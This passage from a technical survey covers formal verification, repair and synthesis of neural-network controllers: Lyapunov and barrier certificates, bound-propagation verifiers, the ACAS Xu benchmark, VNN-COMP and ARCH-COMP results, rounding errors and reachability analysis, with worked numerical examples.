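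The remedy is to divide the scenarios into three groups, one for training, one for choosing between versions and one for a final test that engineers run only once. With a simulator, they can also draw new scenarios for every round, as Roy and colleagues set out to do. However, new scenarios from the same program miss the same kinds of situations, so some from another source are worth adding.

### Repair with guarantees

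Ordinary retraining on counterexamples does not guarantee that a network still handles the situations it handled before. Some repair methods do guarantee this, at least for part of the system's behaviour. In early work, Santa Cruz, Ferlez and Shoukry repaired a controller at one known counterexample while keeping it safe on a separate set of states. Their method requires a network with a particular structure.

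Lu and colleagues protect larger areas. Their algorithm, ISAR, divides the possible starting states into regions and uses a sound verifier to find those from which the controller provably succeeds. It then repairs the failed regions one at a time, using simulated annealing to change the network's weights. For each failed region, it tries to maximise

(average robustness value in the failed region) + λ × (average logarithm of the robustness value in the protected regions).

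The constant λ sets the weight of protection relative to repair. As the robustness value of a protected run approaches zero, its logarithm drops steeply, which discourages changes that would bring the run close to failure. Both averages come from sampled starting states, so the verifier rechecks the regions afterwards.

ISAR repaired 81.4% of the failed regions for an underwater vehicle and 23.5% for "mountain car", a standard test problem in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill. It broke none of the verified regions in either case. None of the five other methods the researchers tried repaired new regions while keeping every verified one. The repaired regions have a weaker guarantee than the verified ones, because a region counts as repaired if the controller succeeds from all the sampled starting states in it.

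Majd, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Repairing Neural Networks for Safety in Robotic Systems using Predictive Models*, train a network to copy expert demonstrations, then repair it to meet safety constraints. They check whether a constraint holds using models that predict quantities such as the chance of a collision. They tested the method on mobile robots and on real lower-leg prostheses. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (2024) collects counterexamples with a runtime monitor and uses them to retrain both a controller and a second network that serves as evidence of the controller's safety.

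Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, do without retraining. Their method, ReachECO, works on learned controllers that divide the possible states into a finite number of cells and take one fixed action in each. If the verifier can't prove a controller safe, ReachECO proceeds as follows:

1. It finds the cells where the proof fails and looks for other actions that would avoid the danger.
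2. If no action helps, for example because a car is already going too fast to stop, it goes back one time step and looks for an earlier change.
3. A solver picks one action for each cell so that all the repairs found so far work together, and tries to stay close to the original controller.
4. The verifier checks the new controller, and the process repeats if the proof fails again.

Cells that need no repair keep their original action. Kresse and colleagues prove that ReachECO always finishes if its solver finds a solution whenever one exists. They also prove that any controller it returns as repaired is safe for the period covered by the proof. ReachECO may instead return "unknown".

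One experiment compared ReachECO with a counterexample-guided retraining loop on a cruise-control system. Given a description of the states in which a crash was already unavoidable, both methods produced provably safe controllers. ReachECO took 2 seconds on average and changed 8% of the cells, while retraining took 25 seconds and changed 97%. Without that description, ReachECO still succeeded but took 19 seconds. Another method, which retrained the controllers using the robustness value as a reward, never produced a controller that was safe in every test run.

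In another test, a car's controller had no failures in 1,000 simulated runs, but the verifier couldn't prove it safe. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the proof then succeeded. The simulated runs had almost never visited some of the repaired areas. The original controller may have had a rare fault there, or the verifier's approximation may have been too coarse. The 1,000 runs without a failure don't rule out a rare fault, because they are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

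So far, ReachECO has worked only on systems with a few state variables. Dividing the space of possible camera images into cells in the same way would produce far too many cells, so ReachECO cannot directly repair a network like TaxiNet's.

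## Finding safe parameters and controllers

Repair starts from one design that fails somewhere. Synthesis starts from a family of designs and looks for one that never fails. Let k stand for the choices open to the engineer, such as a controller's settings, and x for a situation the system may meet. To verify is to take one k and prove that φ(k, x) is true for every x. To synthesise is to answer a harder question:

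Is there a k such that φ(k, x) is true for all x?

The same k has to work in every situation, because the controller often can't detect which situation it is in and so can't choose a k to suit it. For example, a car might use different braking settings on ice and on a dry road, but if it can't detect ice, it needs one setting that is safe on both.

### Reversing the search

A falsifier can also search for a design that performs well if an engineer reverses the sign of its score and lets the design vary instead of the situation.

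Dreossi and colleagues did this with VerifAI for the mountain car, which has to build up momentum to climb a steep hill. They varied the training algorithm and the size of the training set, which are both hyperparameters (settings an engineer fixes before training). They based the score on the distance from the goal and reversed its sign, so that a "counterexample" was a network that reached the top and VerifAI's error table became a list of settings that worked. Engineers can analyse this list as they would a list of failures, for example to find which setting affects training most.

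"Safe hyperparameters" is too strong a name for the settings in the researchers' table, because each entry records only that a network trained with those settings succeeded in the runs tried. That network might fail from another starting position, and a second network trained with the same settings might behave differently.

Success in a few sampled cases is weak evidence of safety. A controller with the cart-pole controller's 3.8% failure rate would pass a test of 20 random configurations 46% of the time (0.962²⁰).

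A better search scores each design by its worst situation:

maximise over k the minimum over x of ρ(k, x).

Here ρ(k, x) is the robustness value of design k in situation x. Finding the inner minimum is a falsification problem, so the engineer has to run a search for every design. To get a guarantee, the engineer has to replace the falsifier with a verifier.

### Counterexample-guided synthesis

Counterexample-guided synthesis divides the work between two programs, a learner and a verifier, and keeps a finite list of situations. The learner proposes a design k that works in every situation on the list. The verifier then searches all situations for one in which k fails. If it finds one, it adds that situation to the list and the learner tries again. If it proves that there is none, k is the answer. Neither program therefore has to consider all designs and all situations at once.

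The method comes from software, according to *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025). A programmer writes a template, or "sketch", of a program with some parts left blank, and the loop fills them in. Suppose the program is c·x + d, and the loop must find c and d that make it match a slower, trusted program on every input. Two counterexamples with different values of x determine c and d, so the next proposal is correct if any correct choice exists. Researchers later used the loop to design digital controllers for physical machines.

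A small control problem illustrates each step. A machine has to hold a quantity at a target, and e is the quantity's current deviation from that target. Without a controller, the deviation at the next time step is ae. The controller subtracts ke, where k is the gain, so the next deviation is (a − k)e. The value of a depends on the load and may be anything from 0.8 to 1.4. The engineer wants the deviation to at least halve at every time step, so |a − k| must be at most 0.5 for every possible a.

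| Round | Gain tried | Counterexample | Gains that pass it | Gains still allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | a = 1.4 | 0.9 to 1.9 | 0.9 to 1.9 |
| 2 | 1.9 | a = 0.8 | 0.3 to 1.3 | 0.9 to 1.3 |
| 3 | 1.1 | none | | |

In the third round, |a − 1.1| is largest at the two ends of the range, where it is 0.3, so the proof covers every a in between. The method therefore needed only two counterexamples to account for every load in the range.

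A gain of 1.3 would also have passed, but with no margin, since |0.8 − 1.3| is exactly 0.5. If the real machine's a were 0.79, that gain would violate the requirement. A gain of 1.1 works for any a from 0.6 to 1.6.

The loop can also prove that no design works. If a ranged from 0.8 to 1.9, the gain would have to be between 0.3 and 1.3 for a = 0.8, and between 1.4 and 2.4 for a = 1.9. These ranges don't overlap, so no single gain works for every value of a, even though each value has a gain that works for it.

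### Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates

Many requirements on controllers have no time limit. For example, a balancing robot must stay upright for as long as it runs. No simulation is long enough to show this, so engineers look for a certificate, which is a function whose behaviour at each state implies a property of entire runs. From here on, x is the state of the system, such as the angle and speed of a pendulum, and the target is x = 0.

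A Lyapunov function V proves that the system settles at the target. It is similar to a measure of energy that keeps draining away, and must meet three conditions:

- V(0) = 0.
- V(x) > 0 at every other state in the region.
- V falls as the system moves. If time advances in steps, V(next state) < V(x) at every state except the target. If time is continuous, ∇V(x)·f(x) < 0, where f(x) is the system's direction and speed of movement at x and ∇V(x) is the slope of V.

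In the gain example, V = e² is a Lyapunov function. With a gain of 1.1, the next deviation is at most 0.3 times the current one, so V falls to at most 9% of its previous value at each step.

The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the system reaches the target. Checking the three conditions throughout a box doesn't prove that the whole box is in this region, because a run may leave the box while V is still falling, and the conditions haven't been checked outside. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, therefore find the lowest value of V just outside the box, in the band that the system can reach in one step. A run that starts in the box with V below that value can't enter the band, since V would have to rise. In their pendulum experiments, the box had an area of 576,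 and the part with guaranteed convergence averaged 132 for their best type of network.

A barrier certificate h proves that the system never enters an unsafe state. It must be negative at every unsafe state and zero or positive at every permitted starting state. Wherever h(x) ≥ 0, it must also satisfy

∇h(x)·f(x) ≥ −αh(x)

for some constant α > 0, as *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) states it. The left-hand side is the rate at which h changes. Far from the boundary h may fall, but where h is zero the right-hand side is zero too, so h can't fall any further and the system can't cross.

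For a car braking towards a stationary obstacle, let d be the gap, v the speed and b the deceleration. The stopping distance is v²/(2b), so h = d − v²/(2b) is the gap left once the car has stopped. While the car brakes, the gap and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate, so h stays constant. A car that starts braking when h ≥ 0 will therefore stop in time.

### Training a network to be the certificate

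No general method exists for finding a Lyapunov function by hand, so researchers train a network to be one. The loop goes as follows:

1. Sample states from the region and train the network V, with a penalty for each state that breaks a condition.
2. Ask a verifier to prove that the conditions hold at every state in the region.
3. If it returns violating states, add them to the training data and resume training.
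4. If it returns a proof, stop.

For one state, the penalty can be as simple as max(0, −V(x)) + max(0, ∇V(x)·f(x)). *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) uses a smoothed version that also slightly penalises states that barely pass. Its verifier divides the region into pieces on which V is linear and returns one violating state for every piece that fails. For an early candidate for one system with three state variables, it found all 221 such states in 12 seconds. The two verifiers the researchers compared it with stop at the first violating state. Before training on states where V fails to decrease, the researchers search around each one for the worst violation nearby.

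A counterexample in this loop is a state at which V violates a condition, though the system may still behave correctly there. For example, if V rises briefly as the pendulum moves toward the upright position, the fault is in V.

The controller may be fixed, as in Yarbrough and colleagues' work, or the loop may train it together with V. Ledesma Martin and Pauli train both in three phases, because joint training from random starting weights often fails. They first train the controller to imitate a standard linear one, then train V for that controller, and finally train the two together. In the last two phases, a fast gradient search supplies counterexamples every ten passes through the data. The slower verifier runs only at the end of each round of joint training.

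A network's architecture can also guarantee some conditions in advance. Ledesma Martin and Pauli's best network computes V(x) = ½‖G(x) − G(0)‖², where G always gives different outputs for different states. This makes V zero at the target and positive everywhere else, so the verifier only has to check that V decreases. On the pendulum, this network passed verification in the first round in all five runs, while a network with a simpler guarantee of positivity needed more than nine rounds on average.

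Barrier certificates have a similar history. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) describes early work that trained a shallow network and verified it once, and later work that used an SMT solver to find counterexamples for further training. An SMT solver is a program that decides whether logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true at once. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes the same cycle between a learner and a verifier.

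### What researchers have certified

*Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2019) was an early version of the loop for Lyapunov functions. It trained a controller and a Lyapunov function on counterexamples from an SMT solver. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) argue that its guarantee is unsound. A Lyapunov proof assumes that the system stays at the target once it gets there, but the 2019 method didn't ensure that the controller's output at the target would keep it there. A solver that checks only the conditions on the Lyapunov function won't detect this.

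The table shows some of the strongest recent results. Li and colleagues' times are for verification alone, and the others include training.

| System | State variables | What the researchers proved | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | convergence from an area of 821 | 4 minutes | Ledesma Martin and Pauli |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | convergence from a volume of 306 | 21 hours | Li and colleagues |
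| Quadrotor moving in a plane | 6 | runs that start in a certain set stay in it | 58 hours | Li and colleagues |
| Two-link robot arm | 4 | V falls while the joints are within 22.5° of the target and moving slowly | 53 minutes | Yarbrough and colleagues |
| Epidemic spreading between 10 places | 10 | V falls at all infection levels from 0 to 100% | 77 seconds | Yarbrough and colleagues |

The epidemic model has the most variables in the table, but it has no controller. The largest systems with a neural controller have four variables, or six if we include the quadrotor, for which the claim is weaker. The arm is certain to converge from a starting state only if the run from that state can't leave the box in which V decreases.

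Ledesma Martin and Pauli reached the area of 821 without retraining, by verifying successive rings around the original box until one failed. A quadratic function, the traditional choice, gave an area of only 324 on the pendulum. But for a vehicle following a circular path, the quadratic function averaged 56, compared with 24 for the best network, and took less than half the time, so it makes sense to try it first.

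For the pole on a cart, Li and colleagues found a region about 330 times as large as the best from the earlier methods they tested, although those methods treated time as a series of steps. They used α,β-CROWN, a verifier designed for neural networks. It took 3 to 4 seconds on each of six systems with two variables, while the SMT solver dReal took between 2 minutes and 11 hours. In Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the α,β-CROWN team reports that a newer technique cuts the time for verifying Lyapunov functions by more than half.

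Li and colleagues had no proof for a quadrotor with 12 variables, but they simulated more than a million runs from the estimated region of attraction, and all of them converged. For starting states drawn in the same way, the rule of three bounds the failure rate at about three in a million with 95% confidence.

These proofs usually leave out a small neighbourhood of the target, where V falls so slowly that numerical checks become unreliable. Ledesma Martin and Pauli point out that the proof may then show only that the system gets close to the target. Yarbrough and colleagues leave out states within 0.000001 units of the target, while the methods they compare with leave out states within distances ranging from about 0.0001 to 0.1.

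### When the loop stops

Each counterexample rules out at least the design that produced it, so the loop must end if the number of possible designs is finite, the learner always fits the whole list of counterexamples, and the verifier always finishes. With a continuous range of designs, the loop can go on forever, as in the earlier example of repairs that approach the right value without reaching it. A neural learner may also fail on old counterexamples after retraining.

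The verifier may not finish either. Yarbrough and colleagues prove that checking a ReLU Lyapunov function is co-NP-complete, so every known method can take exponential time in the worst case. Their check that V falls has no upper limit on its run time.

The last counterexamples also tend to be the hardest to find. An early candidate for the robot arm failed in 545 pieces of the region, and α,β-CROWN found a violation in under 3 seconds. A later candidate failed in only one piece, and α,β-CROWN took 53 minutes to find the violation. Another verifier, Vibecheck, found nothing in an hour, while Yarbrough and colleagues' own verifier found it in 13 seconds.

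Counterexample-guided training can fix the last faults in a nearly working controller, but it may not produce one from scratch. When Li and colleagues trained controllers for the pole on a cart and the planar quadrotor using counterexamples alone, none converged reliably, even in sampled runs. Their full method first estimates the region of attraction by training V to rise from 0 at the target towards 1 at the region's edge, using states from both inside and outside the current estimate. Random sampling would rarely pick states inside, since the region for the pole on a cart filled less than 1% of the training box. After this stage, all the controllers passed the test on sampled runs, but none had a valid proof. Adding the counterexample loop produced a proof for the pole on a cart every time.

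### What a failed run means

In the gain example, an empty range of gains proves that no gain works. A neural learner can't give such a proof, so a failed run may be due to an unsafe controller, a certificate of the wrong form, poor training, or too little time.

A system studied by Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo shows how the form of the certificate can be at fault. Its two variables follow

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + x₁x₂ and dx₂/dt = −x₂.

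The system is stable and every run converges to zero, yet the three researchers proved that no polynomial is a Lyapunov function for the whole plane. A search restricted to polynomials would therefore never find one for the whole plane, though a polynomial can still work on a limited region. Yarbrough and colleagues report that Fossil, a tool that trains polynomial candidates, succeeded in 12 seconds when both variables stayed between −10 and 10. When they let the first variable range from −100 to 100, Fossil timed out after an hour, while their own piecewise-flat network took 19 seconds.

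Time limits also cause failures. In Ledesma Martin and Pauli's pendulum experiments, one type of network failed in one of five runs under a 15-minute limit. The pendulum was controllable, since every other type succeeded in all five runs.

When verification finds a violating state, engineers can narrow down the cause by simulating the system from that state. If the simulation does not converge, the controller needs repair. If it does, they can train the candidate certificate V for longer, change its form or try a smaller region. An approximate verifier may also reject a valid certificate. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) avoids this for ReLU networks by using a necessary and sufficient condition for validity, so any candidate that fails it is invalid.

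Successful runs also need checking, because it is hard to judge a certificate without knowing the size of the region it covers. When Yarbrough and colleagues ran Li and colleagues' method on the robot arm, two runs produced certificates for regions too small to be useful.

### Errors in the model of the machine

Every certificate depends on f, the model of how the machine moves. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* notes that most methods for learning barrier certificates assume that engineers know the system fully.

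A valid safety proof may not prevent a crash if the car brakes less strongly than the model assumes. Dietrich and colleagues' model assumed braking at 8 m/s², but the simulation allowed only 3 m/s². Suppose such a car is travelling at 20 m/s. With b = 8, a gap of 25 metres is sufficient according to the barrier function from earlier. At 3 m/s² the car needs 67 metres to stop, so it hits the obstacle at almost 16 m/s.

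Researchers sometimes simplify f to make the proof easier. Ledesma Martin and Pauli calculate the pendulum's motion in steps of 0.05 seconds, so their certificate covers that approximation and not the continuous motion. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a benchmark that replaces the physics of a quadrotor with a small network trained to imitate it. This is reasonable for comparing verifiers, but a proof about the network doesn't apply to a real quadrotor without a bound on the difference between the two.

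Engineers can include such a bound in the proof. They add a disturbance w to the model, which stands for anything the model gets wrong, and require

V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + ψ(w),

where κ is a fraction between 0 and 1 and ψ(w) never exceeds a limit ν. At each step V loses at least the fraction κ of its value and gains at most ν. Once V is as large as ν/κ, the loss is at least as big as the gain. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* proves that a run starting with V below a level ρ stays below it, provided ν/κ is at most ρ and the condition holds throughout that set without the system leaving the box under study.

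In the gain example, suppose an unmodelled force shifts the deviation by up to 0.1 at every step. With a gain of 1.1 and V = |e|, κ is 0.7 and ν is 0.1. The deviation then shrinks towards 0.1/0.7, or about 0.14, and may never get closer to zero. The guarantee is weaker but still holds despite the error. If the engineer allows for a larger error, the guaranteed bound on the deviation grows, and eventually no certificate exists for the region of interest.

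The controllers in the table also receive the exact state of the machine, which a camera can't provide. Engineers can treat perception errors as another disturbance, but they need a limit on those errors that holds in every situation. No small limit holds for TaxiNet's network, because its estimates were badly wrong where another runway crossed.

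## Proving that no counterexample exists

The repair and synthesis loops above rely on a verifier. For a network by itself, the verifier receives the weights, the range of permitted inputs and a condition on the output.

Consider a network with one input x, between −1 and 1, and the output

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, so y is the absolute value of x and never exceeds 1. The claim that y ≤ 1.5 is therefore true, and the claim that y ≤ 0.9 is false. A general-purpose verifier doesn't reduce the network to this formula, so it has to analyse the network neuron by neuron.

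### Intervals and straight lines

Interval bound propagation, the method that needs the least computation, records only a lower and an upper bound on each neuron's value. Here x and −x both lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU lies between 0 and 1 and their sum lies between 0 and 2. The bound y ≤ 2 is correct but too loose to prove y ≤ 1.5. It allows both ReLUs to equal 1 at once, which would require x to be both 1 and −1.

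Linear bound propagation keeps track of how each neuron depends on the input. If z can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, the graph of ReLU never rises above the straight line that joins its two ends:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

With l = −1 and u = 1, the right-hand side is (z + 1)/2. Adding the bounds for the two neurons gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1.

The two x terms cancel, which proves y ≤ 1.5. In a deeper network, the program starts at the output and replaces each neuron with a linear function of the previous layer until only the inputs remain. It then takes the worst case over the input range.

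The lower bound depends on the slope chosen for each neuron, because ReLU(z) ≥ αz holds for every α from 0 to 1. With slopes of 1 and 0 for the two neurons, the bound is y ≥ x, which guarantees only y ≥ −1. With equal slopes, it is y ≥ 0, which is exact. The verifier α,β-CROWN adjusts these slopes by gradient ascent to tighten the bound.

Neither method proves or refutes the claim y ≤ 0.9. The linear bound of 1 is above 0.9, so the answer is "unknown" until someone tries x = 1. That input gives y = 1, which is a counterexample. Many verifiers therefore start with a quick search for a counterexample and compute bounds only if the search finds none.

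### Branch and bound

When the bounds are too loose, a verifier can split the problem and bound each part separately. Suppose it splits the range of x at zero. In the right half, ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1 and ReLU(−x) is 0, so y is at most 1. The left half gives the same result, so plain interval bounds are enough to prove y ≤ 1.5 after one split.

For the false claim, the verifier splits the right half at 0.5 and proves that the claim holds from 0 to 0.5. It can never prove the claim for the part next to x = 1, however often it splits that part. The search ends when the verifier tests a point above 0.9, which is a counterexample.

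Splitting the inputs works well when there are only a few of them. For images, verifiers usually split on neurons instead. In one branch the input to a ReLU is positive, and in the other it isn't. The ReLU is linear in each branch, which tightens the bounds. Only unstable neurons, those whose input could have either sign, need a split. A hundred of them could still produce 2^100 branches, so a verifier depends on bounds tight enough to discard most branches early.

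### Exact encodings

A network of ReLUs can also go to a general-purpose solver. For a neuron h = ReLU(z), with z between l and u, a mixed-integer solver receives four conditions and a switch δ that must be 0 or 1:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ uδ, h ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

The conditions force h = z when δ is 1 and h = 0 when δ is 0. In the example, the solver finds that the largest y is exactly 1, which settles both claims. An SMT solver, the kind of program that earlier supplied counterexamples for certificates, instead checks whether any x in the range gives y > 1.5.

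If δ may take any value between 0 and 1, the four conditions give the same upper bound as the straight line above. A mixed-integer solver typically starts from this relaxed problem and then branches on the switches, so it also uses branch and bound. Specialised verifiers are faster on large networks because they compute their bounds on graphics processors. According to its developers, α,β-CROWN still uses a mixed-integer solver for smaller networks.

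### How hard the problem is

Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that deciding whether any input to a ReLU network meets a given set of linear conditions on the network's inputs and outputs is NP-complete. Checking a proposed counterexample is easy, but every known method for deciding whether one exists takes exponential time in the worst case.

Building a logic puzzle into a network is one way to see why. 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies a list of clauses, such as "A or not B or C". The network's inputs a, b and c represent these statements, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The neuron ReLU(b − a − c) is then 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. Two more neurons for each input, combined as ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1), give zero only when a is exactly 0 or 1. An input that makes all these quantities zero solves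 the puzzle, so a fast verifier for all ReLU networks could also solve all such puzzles quickly. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* includes 100 networks built from puzzles like this, half of them solvable, to check whether verifiers give the right answers.

The theorem is about the worst case, so a particular network may be easy to verify. It also doesn't cover networks with smooth activation functions or networks connected to a physical machine. Difficulty can also depend on how the network is written. For example, if z always lies between 1 and 2, ReLU(z) is stable and needs no split. The expression ReLU(z − 1.5) − ReLU(1.5 − z) + 1.5 has the same value but contains two unstable neurons. The ReluSplitter benchmark uses this kind of rewriting to turn easy problems into hard ones.

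### ACAS Xu

The best-known test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The benchmark consists of 45 small networks with 300 ReLU neurons each. Each network takes five inputs describing the positions and movements of two aircraft, and outputs a score for each of five possible turn advisories. The system gives the advisory with the lowest score.

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. One of them requires that the network not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft. The competition checks four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, which makes 186 problems. The original verification runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three verifiers solved all 186 problems with a limit of about two minutes each. They proved 139 and found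 counterexamples to the other 47.

A counterexample doesn't necessarily mean a dangerous fault. The first experiments didn't apply all four properties to every network, so some of the 47 counterexamples may concern a network for which the property was never intended. Each of the 139 proofs covers only the network's answer at one moment, within one range of inputs. None of them shows that an aircraft following the advisories avoids a collision, because that depends on how the aircraft and its pilot respond over time.

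### The verification competition

VNN-COMP has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Kaulen and colleagues describe the 2025 edition, which had 16 regular benchmarks and 9 extended ones. A benchmark joined the regular track if at least half of the participants voted for it. Each benchmark was a set of problems whose time limits added up to at most six hours. The organisers ran the tools on rented computers of equal cost, and the teams had to fix their settings before seeing the final problems.

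A tool gains 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one. If two tools give conflicting answers, the one that reports a violation has to supply a valid counterexample. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100.

The table shows the leading tools in the regular tracks of 2025 and July 2026. The last column includes reported violations that lacked a valid counterexample.

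| Year | Tool | Score | Proved | Counterexamples found | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | α,β-CROWN | 1,567 of 1,600 | 1,493 | 1,082 | 0 |
| 2025 | NeuralSAT | 1,430 | 1,382 | 1,055 | 5 |
| 2025 | PyRAT | 1,228 | 1,074 | 1,018 | 0 |
| 2026 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344 of 2,400 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| 2026 | Vibecheck | 2,279 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| 2026 | PyRAT | 1,814 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
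| 2026 | NeuralSAT | 1,726 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |

The 2026 edition had 13 tools, 24 regular benchmarks and 6 extended ones. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the regular track, or about 94%. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had the AI coding tool Claude Code write the runner-up, Vibecheck, over two months.

Those totals are a poor guide to how a verifier would do on a new network, because the benchmarks mix very easy and very hard problems. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that tries a gradient attack and then linear bounds without splitting, solved 46% of the regular problems. Some image benchmarks, however, exclude every image that a simple method could verify. The next table shows how the best tool did on five of the 2026 benchmarks.

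| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Solved by the best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 62 of 62 |
| Image generators | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| CORA image classifiers | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 152 of 180 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |

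A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The image generators include the largest networks in the table but have only five inputs. The largest network in either year's competition was VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but some of its problems allow only a single pixel to change. The two vision transformers in the competition have fewer than 80,000 parameters each, because their proposers cut the number of layers and attention heads to make verification feasible.

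The scoring can also give credit to a tool that proves nothing. SobolBox samples the network's outputs, refines the most extreme ones and reports "holds" if it finds no violation. Its developer calls these answers unsound. SobolBox still received credit for 115 of the 139 true ACAS Xu properties in 2026, because the organisers accept "holds" unless another tool produces a counterexample. A good score is therefore evidence that a tool's answers are usually right, but an engineer who needs a proof has to know how the tool reached them. The organisers eventually want to require proofs that a separate program can check.

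### Rounding errors

Most proofs do not account for rounding in the deployed network, and the effect of rounding can depend on the order of operations. In single precision, a common number format for networks, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Two computers that add the same terms in different orders can therefore get different outputs from the same network and the same input.

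In 2025 the organisers found counterexamples that violated a property on one type of hardware and satisfied it on another. They published two rankings, one that required an exact violation and one that allowed an error of one millionth. More counterexamples counted under the looser rule, so more "holds" answers from other tools were marked wrong. SobolBox's wrong answers rose from 55 to 437, CORA's from 2 to 20 and NNV's from 0 to 19.

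The extra 382 SobolBox answers may still have been right about the original problems, because a property can hold exactly but fail once a tolerance moves the limit by a millionth. The 2026 rules therefore required the input to satisfy the specification exactly. A counterexample whose output missed the limit by no more than 0.0001 still earned points, but it couldn't count against another tool's proof.

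A verifier can make its own arithmetic safe by rounding every bound outwards, and PyRAT's developers report that it is sound in this sense when run on an ordinary processor. The proof must also hold for the deployed program, which does its own rounding. If engineers can show that this rounding changes the output by at most 0.01, they can prove y ≤ 1.49 for the exact network and conclude that y ≤ 1.5 for the deployed one. If the proof has no margin, as with y ≤ 1 in the example, rounding could push the deployed network's output past the bound.

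### What local robustness establishes

Many of the competition's image problems concern local robustness, meaning that the network's answer stays the same when each pixel changes by at most a small amount. The table gives results for four networks that researchers had trained to be easier to verify. They ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test pictures for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per picture. CIFAR-10 contains small pictures in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes.

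| Pictures | Largest change, out of 255 levels | Accuracy | Correct and proved robust | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, wider network | 2 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Of the two networks trained for a change of 2 levels, the wider one may be more robust. Its true robustness is between 60.3% and 74.6%, depending on the pictures on which verification timed out. The loss of accuracy from training for greater robustness is clearer. The network trained to withstand changes of 8 levels classifies 57% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 84% for the one trained for 2 levels.

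Even a change of 8 levels is only about 3% of the brightness range. Moving the camera slightly can change pixels near the edge of an object by much more than that, so these proofs don't cover it. The MetaRoom benchmark covers camera movement, but only over distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre.

Each proof is also specific to one stored picture. A car's camera will never record exactly those 10,000 pictures, and the percentages only estimate how often a proof would succeed on similar ones. A network can also be perfectly robust without being correct, for example by answering "cat" to every picture.

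### Proofs about the closed loop

To prove something about the whole system, a verifier has to follow the network and the machine together. It computes a reachable set, or rather a larger set that encloses it, as follows:

1. Start with a set that contains every permitted starting state.
2. Compute bounds on the network's output for all states in the set.
3. Work out where the machine could go during one control period under any output within those bounds, and enclose the result in a new set.
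4. Repeat from the new set until the time limit of the requirement.

If no set along the way contains an unsafe state, the system is safe for that period. If one does, the result is inconclusive, as with any loose bound.

The main difficulty is that the enclosure can grow even when every real run settles down. Suppose a machine's deviation x becomes x − u at each step, and the network's output u is always half of x, so the deviation halves each time. If x starts between −1 and 1, then u is between −0.5 and 0.5, and a verifier that stores only these intervals computes that the next deviation is between −1.5 and 1.5. After ten steps its interval runs from about −58 to 58, while the true deviation is at most 0.001.

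As with a single network, the solution is to track how the output depends on the input. If the verifier records that u equals 0.5x with an error of at most 0.05, the next deviation is 0.5x with the same error, and the enclosure shrinks towards ±0.1. Modern tools use more flexible shapes and formulas. Many also divide the starting set into pieces, because approximation errors are smaller on a small piece.

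### The 2026 results for neural controllers

Besides the falsification category described earlier, ARCH-COMP has a category for proofs about neural controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four tools on 12 benchmarks. The controllers have at most a thousand neurons and five hidden layers, and none processes images.

In the cruise-control benchmark, a car follows another that suddenly brakes, and the network sets the follower's acceleration every tenth of a second. The leader starts at a position between 90 and 110 metres with a speed of 32 to 32.2 m/s, and the follower starts between 10 and 11 metres with a speed of 30 to 30.2 m/s. For 5 seconds, the gap must stay above 10 metres plus the distance the follower covers in 1.4 seconds at its current speed. All four tools proved that this requirement holds, taking between 0.1 and 3.2 seconds.

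However, a car that ignored the leader and held its speed would also pass. In the worst case, the gap would fall from 79 metres to about 67, which is still above the required minimum of about 52. The car would break the requirement only after about 6.6 seconds. The proof is valid, but its horizon is too short to show much about whether the network brakes properly.

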